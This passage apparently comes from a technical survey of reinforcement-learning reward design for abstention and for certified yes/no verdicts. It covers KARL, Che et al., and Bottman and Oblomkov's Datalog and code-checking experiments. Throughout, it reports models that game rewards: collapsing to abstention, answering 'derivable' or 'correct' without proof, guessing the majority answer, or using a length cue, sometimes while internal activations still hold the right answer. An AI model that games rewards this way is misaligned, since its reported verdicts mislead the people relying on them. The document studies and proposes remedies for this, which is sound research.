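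The collapse on knights and knaves was different because a much better policy was within the model's reach. The λ = 10 model was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, which is above the 95% threshold for λ = 20. Under the harsher penalty, it would still have scored at least 0.66 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.46 per puzzle, while the λ = 20 model scored 0. Training did not reach the better policy, and once every rollout abstains, there is no training signal to make the model start answering again.

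The λ = 10 model also abstained on some puzzles that the unpenalised model usually solved. It abstained 72% of the time on one that the unpenalised model solved in every attempt, which doesn't fit the 91% threshold. It always abstained on another that the unpenalised model solved 87.5% of the time, which is consistent with the threshold.

Even a penalty of 1 can reduce the share of correct answers on questions that a model usually gets wrong. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this penalty with GRPO on factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83.0% of the questions. With an ordinary 1/0 reward, the same model answered 37.0% correctly. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining gets a positive advantage in every such group, and early in training these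 groups greatly outnumber those that contain both correct answers and abstentions.

Che and colleagues show that penalties on hard questions can make a model abstain on easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They also tracked 500 other questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that abstention spread from the hard questions to the easy ones, although the model could still answer the easy ones correctly.

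The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. If a policy answers with probability p, both the reward's push on the log-odds of answering and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting point contain the factor p(1 − p), so both vanish as p approaches zero. Recovery is possible but slow. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and did not start again for roughly 6,000 steps.

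To address this, Gao and colleagues reward abstention only if no rollout in the group is correct, and penalise it otherwise. They begin with a stage in which half the questions have the ordinary 1/0 reward. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B got 26.3% right and abstained on 49.5%. The rule would not work on yes/no puzzles, because eight random guesses almost always include a right answer. It would treat nearly every puzzle as solvable and penalise an honest "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

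Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a score that is highest when the confidence is accurate. The developer then discards low-confidence answers when the model is in use. In their experiments, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a similar method with their own on competition mathematics. The two performed about equally well without a penalty, but at λ = 10 their model got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, while the confidence method got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. Training abstention directly can therefore work better if the training doesn't collapse, and collapse seems less likely when the model can already solve most problems at the start.

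Asking for confidence reports would not remove the advantage of a majority guess. A blind policy on the 80% "yes" task could always answer "yes", report 80% confidence, and earn both the correctness reward and a good score for accurate confidence. But its confidence would be the same on every puzzle, which would make the guessing easy to spot.

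## Paying for a verdict without a proof: the Datalog experiments

Some reward functions reward a verdict that nobody can confirm. A failing input proves that a program is faulty, but no number of passed tests proves that it is correct. If a model gets a reward for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it also gets that reward on every faulty program that the tests miss. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examines when such a reward trains a model to give the unconfirmed verdict everywhere. Its main experiments use puzzles with matched answers, so the drift they found can't come from one answer being more common.

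### Deriving a goal from facts and rules

Datalog is a language of facts and if-then rules. Each puzzle consists of facts, rules and a goal, all built from 20 basic statements called atoms. The solver must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. In this small example, the facts are p1 and p2 and the goal is p4.

| | Derivable puzzle | Underivable puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | p3 if p1 and p2 | p3 if p1 and p2 |
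| Second rule | p4 if p3 | p4 if p6 |
| Third rule | p5 if p6 | p5 if p6 |
| Certificate | Proof: p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, p4 follows from p3 | Closure: p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 |

A closure is a list of everything that can be derived. The checker confirms that no rule adds another atom to the list and that the goal isn't on it. In the example, both remaining rules need p6, which nothing supplies, so the list is complete and p4 can't be derived. With 20 atoms, a closure takes at most 19 lines.

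The generator makes each underivable puzzle by replacing one atom in one rule of a derivable puzzle. The two puzzles have the same facts, number of rules and length, so these features don't indicate which one is derivable, much as in the matched pairs of satisfiability formulas.

### When the unproved verdict pays more

The reward has four levels:

- 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof
- b for "derivable" without a valid proof
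- r for "underivable" with a valid closure
- 0 for "underivable" without a valid closure

Each puzzle is generated with its correct answer, so it would be easy to withhold b on underivable puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov made the reward unequal to imitate code checking with puzzles they could generate at will. Their results are therefore a warning about partial credit for unproved verdicts, but they don't apply to a reward that compares each verdict with an answer key.

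On an underivable puzzle, answering "derivable" always earns b. Answering "underivable" earns r only if the closure is valid, so if the model's closures are valid with probability p, it earns pr on average. The first prediction is that the model will keep giving the harder verdict if

pr/b > 1

With p = 0.77, r must be above 1/0.77, or about 1.30, when b = 1, and above 0.78 when b = 0.6, the value in the experiments. This is the same comparison as the threshold for abstaining under a penalty, except that the guaranteed reward goes to a false verdict instead of to "I don't know".

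The prediction also holds for GRPO if the algorithm subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose k of eight rollouts answer "derivable" and the rest answer "underivable". The expected advantage is (8 − k)/8 × (b − pr) for each "derivable" rollout and k/8 × (pr − b) for each "underivable" one, so every mixed group pushes the model towards whichever verdict has the higher average reward.

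All the runs in the study used this version. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that standard GRPO would lower the threshold for their main model to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. When all the closures in a group are valid, its only rewards are r and b, so the gap between them cancels, as in any group with two reward values. They did not test this prediction by training with standard GRPO.

### Results near the threshold

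Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11,700 puzzles with valid proofs and closures. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, this model recognised about 99% of the underivable ones, a share they call its honesty, and 77% of its closures were valid. They then trained it with GRPO for 100 or 160 steps.

In a control with random rewards, answering "underivable" on an underivable puzzle earned r with probability 0.77, whether or not the closure was valid. The random reward has the same expected value at the start as the reward that depends on a valid closure, but it gives the model no incentive to write better closures.

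The table shows the share of new underivable puzzles that the models recognised at the end, with one figure per run.

| pr/b | r | Checked closures | Random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0% | – |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0% | – |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 0.72 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 0.83 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 1.25 | 0.97 | 96%, 98% | – |
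| 3.00 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |

The models at 0% answered "derivable" to everything. In the first two rows this maximizes the reward, because r is below b and even a perfect closure earns less than an unproved "derivable". The rows from 0.80 to 0.95 are more informative because a valid closure earns more than b, but the starting model's average attempt earns less.

Checking the closures made a large difference in those rows. There were nine pairs of runs below the threshold, including three pairs on harder puzzles. All nine random-pay runs collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with checked closures, five ended with at least 60% of underivable puzzles recognised, two collapsed and two ended in between.

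The reason is that p rises from 0.77 as the model gets better at writing valid closures, the only ones the checker rewards. In the four checked runs at 0.95, p rose to 0.86 or 0.87, which lifted pr/b to about 1.06. To check whether the model was just attempting easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov looked up how often the starting model had succeeded on the same puzzles. By the end, the attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and about 11 of those points came from better closures.

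Below the threshold, the model has to improve quickly, because it practises closures only when it answers "underivable", and training makes that answer rarer. In one run at 0.95, the model recognised 6% of the underivable puzzles at step 80 and 81% at step 120. The two runs at 0.93 differed only in the order of their training puzzles, but one ended at 76% and the other at 35%.

Bottman and Oblomkov also ran puzzles with three-level proofs, where p started at 0.66. Before the runs at pr/b = 0.92 had finished, they recorded a 4% to 13% chance that each checked run would end at 60% or more, and they expected every random-pay run to collapse. The checked runs ended at 20%, 47% and 36%, and the random-pay runs ended at almost zero. Checking the closures therefore lowers the threshold only slightly, and if a designer sets pr/b just below 1, success depends on luck.

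Reinforcement learning changed the verdicts the collapsed models gave, but their internal activations still held most of the information needed for the right ones. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple linear classifier to the starting model's activations. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed two-level models, it still scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

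### The pull of the derivable puzzles

Even above the threshold, training at first made some models worse at recognising underivable puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share they recognised fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

The derivable puzzles caused this dip. The reward on them is about 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so training on them strongly reinforces "derivable". This also makes the model more likely to answer "derivable" on underivable puzzles, because the same parameters produce both verdicts. At a ratio of 1.07, the reward for the right verdict on an underivable puzzle is only pr − b, or about 0.04, higher than for the wrong one. Matching the answers makes the two kinds of puzzle equally common, but the difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts is still over twenty times as large here for derivable puzzles.

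Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition for a training step to make "underivable" more likely on underivable puzzles:

pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c)/(Wₜ × b)

Here c, which is about 1, is the extra reward for the right verdict on a derivable puzzle. Wₒ and Wₜ measure how unsettled the model's verdicts are on derivable and underivable puzzles, respectively. Each puzzle adds h(1 − h) to the total for its type, where h is the probability that the model answers "underivable". This term is 1/4 when both verdicts are equally likely and nearly 0 when the model almost always gives the same one. The success rate p is now also weighted toward unsettled puzzles. The coupling s compares how strongly updates on derivable puzzles and updates on underivable puzzles move the verdict on another underivable puzzle.

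For the starting model, s was 1.03 and Wₒ was 1.57 times Wₜ, which makes κ about 2.7. The first step could therefore help only if pr/b exceeded 3.7, and no run had a ratio that high. But the model soon settled on the right verdict for almost all derivable puzzles, which brought Wₒ and κ close to zero. In the five runs that Bottman and Oblomkov followed closely, the corrected condition first held between steps 11 and 18. Honesty did not start rising until around step 30, partly because the optimiser averages each update with earlier ones.

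The condition is approximate because it replaces the many couplings between individual puzzles with averages. It predicts the direction of a step, but the final outcome depends mainly on whether pr/b exceeds 1 after the derivable puzzles have settled.

### Paying too much for "buggy"

On code, raising r well above the threshold harmed the other verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov used short Python functions from MBPP, a standard set of programming problems. Half were correct, and the other half had a single change that made them fail a hidden test. One faulty function computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression using n − 2 instead of n − 1, so with a first term of 1, a common difference of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9.

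The model earned b = 0.3 for answering "correct" on any program. It earned r for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the faulty function and the original behaved differently. The table shows the verdicts before and after training, with one run per setting. As in the SATBench comparison, the last column is zero for any model that guesses blindly.

| Model | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Sum minus 100 |
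|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before training | 66% | 80% | 46 |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 36 |
| | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 53 |
| | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 38 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% | 39 |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 3 |
| | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 43 |
| | 2.00 | 66% | 78% | 44 |
| | 3.00 | 87% | 52% | 39 |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although that answer gets no reward on a correct program. Between ratios of 1.25 and 3, the two verdict scores changed far more than the last column did. The size of the reward mostly changed which verdict the models preferred and had little effect on their ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones.

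A short calculation suggests why a ratio of 2 worked best. If a model gives a program a probability u of being buggy, answering "correct" earns b and answering "buggy" earns u × pr on average, so "buggy" earns more when u exceeds b/(pr). That cutoff is 80% at a ratio of 1.25, 50% at 2 and 33% at 3. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, a ratio of 2 favours whichever verdict is more likely to be right, while higher ratios can favour "buggy" even when it is probably wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov reached a similar figure from their measured couplings, estimating that the model starts calling correct programs buggy at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2.

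Correct programs in the training set also keep the model from abandoning the "correct" verdict. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of 1.25, within 30 steps it was calling every program buggy, including the correct ones.

This side effect was small on Datalog. The reward there is 1 for a valid proof and less for an unproved verdict, and every model trained with b above zero still recognised at least 97.5% of derivable puzzles.

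### The same threshold for "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model to abstain on grade-school mathematics problems, using the +1, 0, −λ reward from the previous section. Adding λ to all three rewards gives 1 + λ, λ and 0 and leaves the advantages unchanged. Abstaining then earns a guaranteed reward of b = λ, and a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the threshold is λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

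| λ | pr/b | New problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.90 | 1%, 3% |
| 1.88 | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.78 | at least 99% in both runs |

The run at λ = 2.93 resembles the Datalog runs that recovered. Answering earns more reward than abstaining only if accuracy exceeds 75%, and the model passed that level within 40 steps. There was no control with random rewards, so the evidence that improvement saved this run is weaker. At λ = 9.38 the required accuracy was 90%, and the two models reached only 80% and 77% before they stopped answering. They even abstained on every problem the starting model had solved in all eight tries.

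### An even split with one easy answer

Models can also collapse on evenly split puzzles for reasons other than a guaranteed reward. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on puzzles that compare the prices of 15 dishes and ask for one price. Finding it takes a chain of at least five equations. In exactly half of the puzzles, the generator removed one equation from the chain, which makes "Unknown" the correct answer.

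After plain GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every puzzle and scored 50%. Half the puzzles are unanswerable, so "Unknown" is correct half the time, while any given price is rarely correct. Before training, the models got less than 1% of the answerable puzzles right, so "Unknown" was almost the only answer that could earn a reward. On a second set of puzzles, with yes/no answers split about evenly, the models did not collapse to a single answer after plain GRPO, and they scored 50%, 61% and 78%.

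Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts raised one model to 99% on the price puzzles but the other two only to 61% and 66%. Starting with five-dish puzzles brought two models above 90% but left the smallest at 50%.

The price puzzles also contain a length cue, because removing an equation makes a puzzle one sentence shorter. Of the two published examples, the one whose price can be found has 15 sentences and the other has 14. The best model had to compute the price in answerable puzzles, so the cue can't explain its 99% on those, but the cue could have helped with the unanswerable ones.

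### Requiring a certificate for both verdicts

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid certificate and 0 for everything else, including a correct verdict without a certificate. A wrong verdict always scores 0, because an underivable goal has no valid proof and a derivable goal has no valid closure. Models trained this way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. Their closures also improved, with p rising from 0.77 to 0.86 on the two-level puzzles and from 0.66 to 0.77 on the three-level ones.

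The starting models already recognised over 94% of the underivable puzzles, so these runs show that the reward can preserve correct verdicts, but not that it can teach them. A model that can't yet write valid certificates would earn zero on every rollout and learn nothing. These models avoided that problem because they had first been fine-tuned on worked examples.

The effect also depends on keeping the reward in place. When Bottman and Oblomkov switched the two-level model to the unequal reward at a ratio of 0.60, the share of underivable puzzles it recognised fell to zero within 60 steps. A milder unequal reward (r = 0.83, b = 0.6) did less damage. Three runs of the three-level model ended at 78% to 82%, compared with 20% to 47% for models that had not first trained on certificates alone.

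A small bias can remain if one certificate is harder to write than the other. The fine-tuned models give the verdict before the certificate. If 95% of a model's proofs and 77% of its closures are valid when the verdict is right, "underivable" has the higher expected reward only when the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.95/(0.95 + 0.77), or 55%. This bias is far smaller than the one created by a guaranteed reward for one verdict.

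The method is feasible when both verdicts have certificates that a model can write out and a program can check quickly. Many of the yes/no puzzles in the earlier cases meet this condition.

| Question | Certificate for "yes" | Certificate for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the goal follow from the rules? | A proof | The closure |
| Does a route connect two nodes? | The route | All the nodes reachable from the first one |
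| Does an undirected graph contain a cycle? | The cycle | An order for removing the nodes so that each has at most one edge left when its turn comes |
| Is a 3-SAT formula satisfiable? | An assignment | No short certificate known for every formula |
| Is a program faulty? | An input on which it fails | None that tests can supply |

Small satisfiability puzzles are an exception to the fourth row. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a model could name a clause that each one makes false.

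Puzzles with the verdict "unknown" need a third kind of certificate. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to argue for each of three verdicts and reward valid proofs of "true" and "false" in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The argument for "unknown" has no proof target, so it earns no proof reward. In puzzles with a limited number of true-or-false statements, a designer could ask for two assignments of truth values that satisfy all the premises, one making the queried statement true and the other making it false. Together, these assignments prove that the premises don't settle the question.

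Another option is to use only questions whose correct answers have proofs. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. The correct option in their logic problems always follows from the premises, and they reward each valid step of the derivation. On hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.9% with this step-by-step checking and 37.9% without it. As with training only on satisfiable formulas, the model gets no practice at recognising when nothing follows.

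If one verdict has no certificate, the generator's answer key can still be used to withhold reward when that verdict is false, but the size of the reward for a correct verdict matters. Suppose a model earns 1 for answering "satisfiable" with a valid assignment and v for a correct "unsatisfiable". On matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" earns v/2 on average. A model that always tries to write an assignment, and succeeds on 60% of the satisfiable formulas, earns 0.3, so trying earns more than the blind guess if v is below 0.6.
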